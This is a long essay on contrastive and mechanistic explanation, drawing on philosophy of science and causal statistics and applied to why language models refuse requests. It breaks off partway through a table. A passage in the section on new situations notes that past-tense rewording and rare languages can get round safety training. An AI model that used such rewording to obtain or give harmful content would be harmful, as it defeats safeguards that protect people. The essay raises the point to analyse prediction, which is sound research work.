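# Contrastive and mechanistic explanation: why a system did one thing, how it is able to do many, and which explanation predicts new behaviour

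## Two questions about a system: why it did this, and how it is able to

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one event happened rather than another. A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's parts and their organisation enable it to behave in a range of ways. Philosophers and social scientists developed both ideas to explain ordinary events, organisms and machines, and researchers now apply them to neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI.

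The philosopher Petri Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, uses a glass to separate the two questions. "Why did the glass break?" is answered by an event, such as a hammer blow or a high note. "What makes it fragile?" is answered by its molecules and the bonds between them, and the answer is the same whether or not anybody ever hits it. A third question, "How did it become fragile?", is answered by a history of the process that left the material breakable. "Why is the glass fragile?" can mean either of the last two, so a person who asks it may get a true answer to the question they did not mean.

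The explanandum, the thing one is trying to explain, can be an event, such as a glass breaking, or a capacity, such as its fragility. A capacity, or disposition, is what the glass would do under specified conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) presents this as a puzzle, since an object need never do anything in particular to have its dispositions. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still disposed to shatter when struck. Ylikoski points out that when people call a glass fragile but not an iron bar, they are assuming room temperature and an ordinary blow. If the bar were cold enough, it would probably break too.

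A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. (AI researchers also use the word for an input that they have edited to find out.) The obvious definition of fragility is a counterfactual: a fragile thing is one that would break if struck. David Lewis set out that definition in *Finkish Dispositions* in order to reject it. He was persuaded by a counterexample from C. B. Martin, one version of which involves a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live just as something is about to touch it. Current would flow if the wire were touched, even though the wire is dead until then. A simpler counterexample is a fragile glass in good packing material, which would not break if struck. Philosophers still disagree about what to say of both cases, but in practice the result of a test can fail to match a system's disposition, either because something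 around the system affects the result or because the test itself changes the system.

A question about why something happened usually implies a comparison with something that did not. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences can offer AI researchers, calls the event that occurred the fact and the event that did not the foil, terms it takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That answer is good if the foil is leaving the door closed, but poor if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. The questioner needs a difference-maker, a factor whose change would have changed the event being explained, and the choice of foil determines which factors qualify.

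Finally, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they give a system a capacity. The organisation matters as much as the parts. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses in any arrangement, with a mantle clock, which would no longer be a clock if its parts were swapped around. Ylikoski's fuller theory treats both causes and mechanisms as matters of counterfactual dependence, so the two kinds of explanation answer different questions and need not compete.

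### Neural networks in brief

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, called neurons because they loosely resemble the ones in brains. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. An input, such as a sentence or a picture, enters as numbers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. During training, an algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast number of examples to reduce the network's errors. In ordinary use after training, the weights stay fixed while the activations differ with every input.

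Language models are networks that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce more text one token at a time. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, which gives it general knowledge of language and the world. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller, more selective set of examples to shape how it responds, and this is usually when they train it to refuse harmful requests.

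The training data covers only part of what users will type. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from the inputs a model was trained or studied on. Good performance on familiar data does not guarantee good performance on such inputs.

The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program that runs it often then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. The same model can therefore refuse a request on one occasion and grant it on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, running each request 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal,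 a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got more than one label. Some labels still varied at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to mistakes by the labelling model.

The instability varied widely by type of request. In the model that Larsen studied most closely, 89 per cent of the requests for copyrighted material fell below his threshold for a stable decision, while none of the requests about self-harm did, though there were only fifteen. If a model refuses a request twenty times out of twenty, it is sensible to ask why it refused on any one occasion, but if it refuses ten times out of twenty, any single refusal is partly due to chance, and it is better to explain the rate.

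### The same questions, asked of a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. The model refused, although it would write an advertisement for either substance on its own.

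When we ask why the model refused this request, the fact is the refusal and the foil is a finished advertisement. The difference-maker is the pairing of the two chemicals, because the model writes the advertisement if either one is removed. Anyone with access to the model can establish this by editing the prompt, without looking at the weights. The answer depends on its foil, as Elizabeth's did. The pairing would not explain why the model refused outright rather than writing the advertisement with a safety warning, since both chemicals are in the prompt either way.

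Editing the bleach prompt cannot show how the model is able to recognise harmful requests at all. To study how the model works, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the network out of units called features, many of which respond to a concept that people can recognise, and traced how the features influence one another. They then suppressed groups of features in the original model to see whether the output changed as they had predicted from the tracing. They found that refusals involve two steps. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, feed into more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, and these general features promote refusal. This is an explanation of a capacity, and the bleach refusal is only one instance of its use.

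The third question about the glass also has a counterpart here, which is how the capacity arose. When Lindsey and colleagues built their features from pre-training text alone, very few of the features related to refusal. They take this as a hint that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then connects these into a general category of harmful requests. They present this as a hypothesis, and it is more speculative than the rest of the account.

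This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* as the attempt to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their mechanisms. It is much harder than editing a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in network also only approximates the original.

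### Three sorts of new situation

A deeper explanation is not necessarily a better guide to what a system will do next, because explaining and predicting are different achievements. A falling barometer, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, allows a forecast of a storm but does not explain it. Predicting what a system will do next also covers at least three sorts of situation: a nearby change, a new kind of input and a changed system.

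A nearby change is a small edit to a known case, such as a slightly softer blow to the glass. For a language model, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) has good examples. It includes pairs of requests about the same named event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. It also includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "morphine" in academic chemistry. Contrastive explanations should predict behaviour well after such changes, because they already contain a claim about an edited case. For example, "It would have written the advertisement had the prompt not mentioned ammonia" is a prediction that is easy to check.

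But how similar two requests look to a reader may not match how similar they are inside the model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies why models refuse harmless requests. It takes harmful training examples, removes the openly harmful words and calls the remaining phrasing a refusal trigger. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal activations than harmless requests that they accepted. So a person who reasons only from the meaning of a request could wrongly predict the effect of a small edit, and some knowledge of the internals might correct the prediction.

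A new kind of input is one unlike those studied, such as twisting the glass instead of striking it, or asking a model for something dangerous in a language that is rare in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards sometimes fail in such languages. The contrast between two English prompts about cleaning products does little to help predict whether the model will refuse. Knowledge of the mechanism might help more. If the features for harmful requests respond to the foreign text as they do to English, one would expect a refusal, and if they don't respond, one would not. But this prediction assumes that the same mechanism operates in both cases, which nobody has checked when the input is new. Similarly, an account of why the iron bar withstands a hammer at room temperature may be correct and still mislead someone about a very cold bar.

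It can be hard to tell in advance whether an edit is a nearby change or a new kind of input. Researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. The edit looks trivial to a reader, but a natural guess is that the model's fine-tuning examples were mostly in the present tense, in which case the reworded request may be a new kind of input for the model.

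A changed system is one that somebody has altered or replaced, so any explanation of the original, contrastive or mechanistic, is an explanation of a different system. Lewis observed that things can gain and lose dispositions. Glass-blowers, for example, anneal glass to make it less fragile. Developers often retrain models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

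A mechanistic explanation has an advantage when a system changes, because it includes claims about what would follow if the parts were different. Someone who knows which components produce refusals can at least ask whether retraining touched them. But Ylikoski notes that two objects can have the same capacity even if their parts are quite different. A replacement model might refuse all the same requests by other means, in which case the old record of what gets refused would still be useful but the old description of the components would not. A developer can also change what users see without altering any weights, by putting a filter around the model to block dangerous outputs. As with the packed glass, the behaviour will change again when someone removes the filter.

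There is no reason, then, to expect one winner for all three situations.

### Who needs which answer

When a computer system turns down a person's loan application, she wants to know why it refused her rather than approving her, and what would have changed the decision. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) cites an argument by Sandra Wachter and colleagues that explanations of this form can tell people enough to understand a decision and contest it, without anyone having to examine the system's internal mechanism. A diagram of the network's internals would be little use to her, whatever the law entitles her to. She mostly needs to predict the effect of small changes, such as whether the system would approve a smaller loan or a higher income, though those predictions may no longer hold if the lender retrains the system before she reapplies.

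Someone deciding whether a system is safe to deploy has to judge behaviour that mostly hasn't happened yet. Developers and regulators have begun to discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a given setting. Such an argument has to cover requests that no tester thought of, and it may have to still hold after the next round of fine-tuning. Testing alone is weak support, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before deployment often fail to predict how systems behave in real use. A sound account of the mechanism would be valuable, just as engineers want to know what a bridge is made of as well as how many lorries have crossed it. Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how near such an account is. They write that if they searched a model with their methods and found nothing wrong, this should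 lower suspicion of the model only very modestly, since there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

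## Explaining why one thing happened rather than another

Philosophers worked out most of the theory of contrastive explanation in the 1980s, starting from the observation that a plain "why" question is often ambiguous. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel used a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery stores. Garfinkel concluded that we always explain why something is the case rather than particular alternatives.

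Bas van Fraassen had made much the same proposal a year earlier in *The Scientific Image*. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells van Fraassen's example, the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer "Because he was hungry" is good if the foil is Adam throwing the apple away, but not if it is Adam eating some other fruit. If the foil is Satan eating the apple, the answer works only if Satan was not hungry.

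Germund Hesslow used contrasts to solve another problem, which is that every event has far more causes than anyone would mention. When a barn burns down, the causes include a dropped cigarette, dry hay, oxygen and the absence of sprinklers, yet most people are satisfied to hear about the cigarette. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* summarises Hesslow's view that this is because we are comparing this barn with other barns. On this view, a cause explains the fire if this barn would not have burned without it and the other barns would have burned with it. The cigarette meets both conditions, but oxygen fails the second because other barns contain it and have not burned.

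Other barns are only one possible foil. *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (Ylikoski, 2001) lists five sources of foils that Hesslow proposed: what is usual for things of that kind, how the same thing was at an earlier time, a theoretical ideal such as the healthy body in medicine, what the questioner expected, and what somebody ought to have done. Our interests determine which foil we choose, but Ylikoski argues that they don't affect whether an answer is adequate once we have chosen it.

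### The difference condition

David Lewis proposed in 1986 that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of what happened (the fact) that would not have been a cause of the alternative (the foil), had the alternative happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His wish to see friends does not explain the choice, because he had friends in both places.

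Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to Lewis's test. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would still not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it would pass the test. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton's difference condition instead requires an actual difference between the two histories. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart in the events that ended without Q. The Monash invitation meets this condition only if Oxford did not invite him.

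The best-known test case is paresis, a disease of the nervous system that develops in a small percentage of people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. Kitcher traces the example to Michael Scriven. In Lipton's version, Smith has paresis and Jones does not. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones became ill. If Jones had untreated syphilis too, Smith's syphilis would still be just as much a cause of his paresis, but it would not explain why he rather than Jones became ill.

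Nobody can answer that second version, because the example assumes that doctors do not know why some people with syphilis develop paresis and others do not. There may be a difference they have yet to discover, or the disease may progress by chance, in which case there is no answer. In the first version, the explanation rules out the foil without guaranteeing the fact. A doctor who knew both medical histories could have predicted that Jones would not get paresis, but not that Smith would. So a good contrastive explanation of a past event may not have been enough to predict it.

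Some contrasts fail for the simpler reason that the two alternatives are unrelated and could both be true. Ylikoski borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober: "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?"

Lipton admitted that his condition was incomplete. Two histories usually differ in many ways, and the condition does not identify which differences matter. Ylikoski also requires a mechanism, meaning some account of how the cited cause ensures that the fact occurs instead of the foil. He uses this requirement to rule out explanations that cite a symptom as the cause. If light from distant stars showed no red shift, we would conclude that the universe was not expanding, so a careless counterfactual test would make the red shift explain the expansion. The mechanism requirement rules this out because there is no account of how a red shift could make a universe expand. The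 account can be sketchy, and in everyday cases people leave it out because everyone already knows it.

### Are these just two ordinary questions?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" If so, we could explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away by explaining why he ate it and why he did not throw it away.

The main problem with this proposal is that the contrast can be much easier to explain than the fact. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. In Gijsbers's example, a man who is repeatedly sticking a knife into his hand tells you that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. That may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but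 it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself. Paresis raises the same problem for Temple. We can explain why Smith rather than the healthy Jones got paresis, but we couldn't if we first had to explain why Smith got it.

Ylikoski also reports an objection by David Ruben. If someone explained why snow is white and, separately, why grass is not red, it would be very odd to say that they had explained why snow is white rather than grass being red. Unlike "and", "rather than" requires the two things to be relevant to each other.

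Christopher Hitchcock rescued the reduction by proposing that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking it as given that either P or Q would happen. Given that Lipton was going to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain why he went to that one rather than the other. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) counted this repair as a defeat for Temple's side, because we are not entitled to assume "either P or Q" when answering a plain "why P?" question. By 2018 Gijsbers thought the remaining dispute was merely verbal. On this later view, a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full explanation, which nobody ever gives because it would have to list every difference-maker.

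I think the reconciliation works, but the repair matters more than which side was right. Contrastive explanations are easy to give because they take so much for granted. Lipton's preference would help us predict which of two plays he will choose next time he goes to the theatre, but not whether he will stay at home.

### From philosophy into AI

Tim Miller brought this work to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, for which he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that researchers who built explanation tools mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't understand it.

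Miller drew four main conclusions about what people want from explanations. They ask why P happened rather than Q (the foil), even when they leave Q unsaid. They expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them, and biases affect which causes they pick. They care more about causes than about probabilities, and a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with an underlying cause. Finally, they treat explanation as a conversation, in which the explainer should consider what the other person already believes. The foil helps with this, because it often shows what the questioner had expected to happen.

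In one experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and tracked their eyes while they judged what would have happened without the collision. Their gaze followed the path the ball would have taken. This is good evidence that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes, at least in simple physical scenes. It does not show that the explanations people like are the ones that help them predict. Miller also focused mainly on everyday explanations of particular events, and much less on the general theories scientists use for prediction.

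### One case or two

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller turned Lipton's condition into formal definitions. He used structural causal models, which consist of variables and of functions that compute some variables from others. His example is an imaginary program that labels pictures of insects and spiders by five features:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
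| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program outputs "unknown" for any combination that is not in the table.

Suppose the program labels a picture as a bee, and someone asks why it chose "bee" rather than "fly". Miller calls this a counterfactual question, because there is only one picture and the foil is imaginary. The first half of the answer gives features of the actual picture that helped to cause the label "bee". The second half gives different values for the same features, which would help to cause the label "fly" in some situation that the model allows. The two halves must not share any values, and the pair must be as large as possible. Here the answer is that the picture shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The six legs, five eyes and compound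 eyes also helped to cause the label "bee", but the answer omits them because flies have them too.

Miller remarks that someone who knew only the number of wings could still give a satisfactory answer by pointing out that the picture shows four wings and a fly would have two. But if we remove two wings and leave the stinger, the picture matches no row of the table, and the program outputs "unknown". We have to change both features to get "fly". Miller proves that making all the changes in a complete answer produces the foil, but making those in a partial answer may not.

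The other sort of question, which Miller calls bi-factual, compares two things that both happened, such as why the program labelled this picture a bee but that one a fly. The answer in this example is the same pair, but the second picture supplies the other half, so nobody has to imagine it.

A bi-factual question can also compare two versions of a program. In another of Miller's examples, the old version sets a variable R to the larger of two inputs, P and Q, and the new version sets R to P. If P is 1 and Q is 0, both versions set R to 1 and give the same output. When someone asks why the output stayed the same after the update, the answer cites the change in the rule. Knowing the rules also lets us predict that the two versions would give different outputs if P were 0 and Q were 1, which we could not tell from the matching outputs alone.

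*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines both sorts of question in formal logic and adds a third part to the answer, which describes what the two cases share. If we ask why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" is not one of the differences, but it may belong in the shared part because it separates cats and dogs from crows. Most everyday explanations leave out the shared part.

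### Did the aspirin cure her?

Miller's definitions take the rules of the system as known. Medical researchers usually know only how often people recover, which makes a contrastive question about one person hard to answer. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate this with Ann, who has a headache. If she wonders whether taking aspirin will cure it, she is asking about the effects of causes. If she has taken aspirin and recovered, and wonders whether the aspirin cured her, she is asking about the causes of effects. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, notes that questions about the causes of effects matter greatly in court, where someone may be held responsible. He argues that answering them seems to require counterfactuals, whereas predicting the effects of a treatment does not.

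Suppose that in a very large randomised trial on people like Ann, 30 per cent recovered with aspirin and 12 per cent recovered without it. This is all Ann needs to decide whether to take the aspirin. It is not enough to tell her afterwards whether the aspirin cured her, because that depends on how the two groups of recoverers overlap. Let x be the proportion of people who would recover with aspirin but not without it. The rest of the table then follows from the trial's totals:

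| | Would not recover without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | x | 0.30 − x | 0.30 |
| Would not recover with aspirin | 0.88 − x | x − 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

No proportion can be negative, so x must lie between 0.18 and 0.30. Ann took aspirin and recovered, so she is in the top row. The probability that the aspirin made the difference is therefore x divided by 0.30, which is between 0.6 and 1.

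Among a hundred people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. At the lower extreme, those 12 would also recover with aspirin, so the other 18 of the 30 recover because of it, and 18 out of 30 is 0.6. At the upper extreme, aspirin would prevent those 12 from recovering and would cure 30 other people. That sounds far-fetched for aspirin, but the trial cannot rule it out, because nobody in it both took the aspirin and did without it. The average benefit is 18 percentage points either way. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) makes the general point that the average effect is not enough to settle what caused a particular outcome.

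The lower bound is 1 minus 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the recovery rate with treatment divided by the rate without it. Here RR is 2.5. Whenever RR exceeds 2, the probability of causation exceeds one half, and civil courts often want to know whether it does. If RR is below 2, the data cannot establish that the probability is above one half, but *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that such data do not show it is below one half either.

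More information can narrow the range. If we knew enough about how aspirin works to be sure that it never prevents a recovery, the bottom right entry would be zero, x would be 0.18, and the probability would be exactly 0.6. So some knowledge of the mechanism can help answer a contrastive question that no amount of trial data could settle. Data on what people choose for themselves can help too. Dawid and his co-authors describe a case in which everyone who would recover without aspirin also chooses not to take it. Anyone who takes aspirin and recovers must then have recovered because of it, so the lower bound rises to 1.

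### Running the same case again

We can't give Ann the same headache twice. Lipton observed that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, and that we compare Smith with Jones because we can't compare Smith with a Smith who stayed healthy. With a neural network, we often can make the ideal comparison. For example, the model refused the bleach and ammonia request but would have granted it without the ammonia. If the program always picks the most likely token, we can run both versions of the request on the same weights and see both outcomes for a single case, so we don't need bounds.

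We still have to choose the foil. Dawid and colleagues point out that if Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken three, or taken paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Likewise, a request that does not mention ammonia might mention bleach alone, or bleach and vinegar. Bleach and vinegar also give off a toxic gas, so the model might well refuse that request too. Everything else has to stay the same, including any hidden instructions the developer places before the user's message.

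Much of Ann's problem returns when a model samples its outputs at random. Suppose a model refuses a request 30 per cent of the time when the request contains a certain word and 12 per cent of the time when it does not. We can measure both rates as precisely as we like by running the model many times. But they are the same rates as in the aspirin trial, so we again know only that the probability that the word caused any particular refusal is between 0.6 and 1.

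Rerunning the model with the same random numbers but without the word gives a definite answer, though one that depends on how the program uses those numbers. A simple program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and refuse if it is below 0.30 with the word, or below 0.12 without it. Of the draws that lead to a refusal with the word, 40 per cent would have led to one anyway, so the word made the difference in the other 60 per cent. A second program could refuse below 0.30 with the word but above 0.88 without it. Its refusal rates are the same as the first program's, but no draw produces a refusal both times, so the word made the difference in every refusal that occurs with it. Real language models draw a number for every token, which complicates the calculation but does not remove the problem.

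Ylikoski would say that when an outcome is random, we should explain its probability rather than the outcome itself. He imagines a device with a switch that selects one of two biased coins, one with a 0.65 probability of landing heads and the other with a 0.35 probability. The position of the switch explains why the chance of heads was 0.65 rather than 0.35, but if the toss is truly random, nothing explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails. Sober sets a weaker limit, that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why one outcome occurred rather than another only if it makes the first more probable. Both would reject explaining heads by the coin biased towards tails, but only Ylikoski's rule also excludes explaining heads by the coin biased towards heads. Both limits are a further reason to explain a sampled model's refusal rate rather than any single refusal.

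There is an exception when one of the rates is zero. If the model refuses half the time with the word and never without it, the lower bound is 1, and the word was necessary for every refusal that occurred. The word then explains why the model refused this request when it would have granted the edited one, just as syphilis, in the paresis case, explains why Smith rather than the healthy Jones became ill. It does not explain why the model refused this request on this run but granted it on others. It also takes many runs to be confident that a rate is zero, because a model that refuses 10 per cent of the time has about a one in eight chance of producing no refusals in twenty runs.

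### Predicting from a difference-maker

Once we know that a factor made the difference, we can predict what will happen when it changes again, provided that the background stays the same. Lipton's example of a famine in India shows why the background matters. A drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in other years. The government's failure to store food explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. Someone who knew only about the drought might predict a famine whenever the rains failed. That prediction would be good until the government stored enough food, and then it would be wrong, even though the drought would still explain why the earlier famine happened when it did.

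Asking about the same event with several foils can reveal more of the background. Comparing with other countries reveals the missing food reserves, which we take for granted when comparing with other years. Similarly, someone studying the bleach refusal could change the chemicals, then the form of the request, then the hidden instructions, to find out which of them the refusal depends on.

Contrastive questions hold fixed everything the fact and the foil have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed. Lipton counted this as an advantage. It makes explanation easier, because we do not need to know what the shared conditions are. It is a weakness for prediction, because we cannot check whether a condition still holds if we do not know that we are relying on it.

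## Explaining how a system is able to do what it does

When we ask a contrastive question, we take the system's workings for granted. To explain those workings, we have to explain a capacity instead of an event. Philosophers came to this subject through a puzzle about what we explain when we say that the function of the heart is to circulate the blood. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who wrote the classic accounts around 1960, thought we were explaining why animals have hearts.

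In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that the heart's pumping explains how an animal is able to circulate its blood, rather than why the animal has a heart, which earlier accounts of function had tried to explain. An artificial pump can circulate blood too, so the need for circulation does not explain why the body contains a heart instead of something else that does the same job. Cummins accepted that a function can explain why an object is there if somebody put it there on purpose. The upright part of a sundial is there because its maker expected its shadow to show the time. But if the upright is a piece of a ruined building that happened to fall on a mosaic, its usefulness for telling the time does not explain how it got there, even if people have used it that way for centuries. Cummins thought that the heart's usefulness for pumping blood likewise does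 not explain why the heart is there.

### Taking a capacity apart

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), Cummins argued against the view that scientists explain things by showing that they follow from laws. He noted that psychologists call most of their laws "effects" and treat them as needing explanation. In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Saying that someone misheard a word because of the McGurk effect only repeats what happened. Molière mocked doctors for the same mistake by having them say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

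Cummins holds that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. His method, functional analysis, breaks a capacity into simpler capacities and describes how they are organised. On an assembly line, each worker can do one simple job, and the factory can make cars because the workers do those jobs in the right order.

Another of his examples is multiplying 27 by 32. Someone who uses the method commonly taught in schools goes through these steps:

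1. Multiply 27 by the 2 in 32. Two sevens are 14, so write 4 and carry 1. Two twos are 4, and the carried 1 makes 5. The first row is 54.
2. Multiply 27 by the 3 in 32. Three sevens are 21, so write 1 and carry 2. Three twos are 6, and the carried 2 makes 8. The second row is 81.
3. Shift the second row one place to the left, because the 3 stands for thirty. It becomes 810.
4. Add the rows, one column at a time. The answer is 864.

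None of these steps requires the capacity to multiply two-digit numbers. The person only has to remember the products of single digits, add small numbers, carry and shift. The organisation matters too, because without the shift the rows would add up to 135.

The analysis covers numbers that this person has never multiplied, and it also lets us predict mistakes. Someone who believes that three sevens are 24 will answer 894. They will also go wrong on any other problem that needs that product, but they will still get 24 times 12 right.

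Cummins adds that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind. Saying that someone can multiply slightly smaller two-digit numbers would do little to explain how they multiply two-digit numbers.

As far as anyone knows, the steps in the example are capacities of the whole person and not of particular parts of the brain. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) argues that a functional analysis can be a good explanation even if it doesn't identify any components. But Cummins requires the analysis to eventually reach capacities that we can explain by the make-up of the system, because otherwise we have no reason to think that the system works that way. Cummins's requirement is safer for predicting behaviour, because we can't predict which mistakes a person will make from a procedure that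 could produce the right answers but that the person doesn't use.

### From capacities to mechanisms

In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon drew a related distinction between etiological explanations, which give the causes that led up to something, and constitutive explanations, which describe the mechanism that underlies it. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, call these explaining a thing "from before and from within". For example, an account of how a glass became fragile explains its fragility from before, and an account of its molecules explains it from within.

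Siegel and Craver use a balloon to show why the distinction matters. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to its amount. Together with the hair dryer, the law helps explain why the balloon popped, because it implies that the gas would have expanded less if Anna had heated it less. But the law does not explain why gases expand when heated, since it is just a more precise statement of that fact. To explain that, we need to describe what the molecules do.

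Salmon never worked out a theory of constitutive explanation, and Siegel and Craver think his theory of causation prevented it. He thought causes act when two processes meet, exchange something such as momentum, and carry it away with them. A whole and its parts can't meet and separate, because they are always in the same place.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver offered a general account of mechanisms in 2000, drawing on examples from biology. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) notes that more recent definitions leave out regularity, so a mechanism can work only occasionally, or only once.

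In 2007, Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it can change what the whole system does, and if changing what the whole system does can change what the part does. For example, if a brain region called the hippocampus belongs to the mechanism by which a rat navigates a water maze, then damaging it should make the rat worse at navigating, and putting the rat in the maze should make the hippocampus more active.

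Experiments of this kind can mislead. Siegel and Craver point out that a brain region may become active only because it receives signals from the region that produces the capacity. Damage to one region may cause swelling in the region next to it, and electrical stimulation may spread to nearby regions. In each case, the result is real but does not show whether the region helps to produce the capacity.

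### Why parts do not cause capacities

Ylikoski writes explanations of events and explanations of capacities as two parallel formulas:

| Explaining an event | Explaining a capacity |
|---|---|
| Event e happened in circumstances R because of events c1, …, cn and their arrangement in space and time. | System S has capacity k in circumstances T because of its components s1, …, sn and their organisation O. |

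Ylikoski argues that although the formulas look alike, "because" stands for causation in the left-hand one and constitution in the right-hand one. In constitution, a change in a system's parts changes its capacities at the same instant, whereas causes take time to produce their effects. A system and its parts also aren't separate things, as a cause and its effect are, so we can't change the parts without changing the system.

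Ylikoski also rejects the idea that a capacity is just a certain arrangement of parts, because different arrangements can give the same capacity.

Researchers still discover how a system is constituted by causing changes in it, as Craver's test requires.

### Capacities have contrasts too

Ylikoski uses an example of two laptops to show that we can ask contrastive questions about capacities. Suppose you and a friend own the same model, but yours is much slower at heavy computation. To explain why, you would ignore the keyboards and hard drives, which are the same in both machines, and the sticker on one of them, which has no effect on speed. Your friend's laptop is faster because it has twice as much memory. This explanation is contrastive because it accounts for why your laptop is slow rather than fast like your friend's. It is also a small piece of mechanistic explanation because it explains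 a capacity by a part.

Ylikoski distinguishes a simple claim like this from a fuller account, which says why the difference matters and how its effect depends on the background. When a laptop runs out of memory, it has to keep moving data to and from its much slower storage. So adding memory speeds up only the tasks that would otherwise run out of it. Someone who knew only the simple claim might buy more memory to speed up a task that never fills the memory the laptop already has.

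"Contrastive" and "mechanistic" are therefore not opposites. We can explain either an event or a capacity, and in each case we can compare it with one foil or with many:

| | One contrast | Many contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Why did Anna's balloon pop rather than stay whole? Because she heated it. | How did the balloon come to pop as it did? An account of the heat, the gas and the rubber would also say why it popped then rather than sooner, and where it split. |
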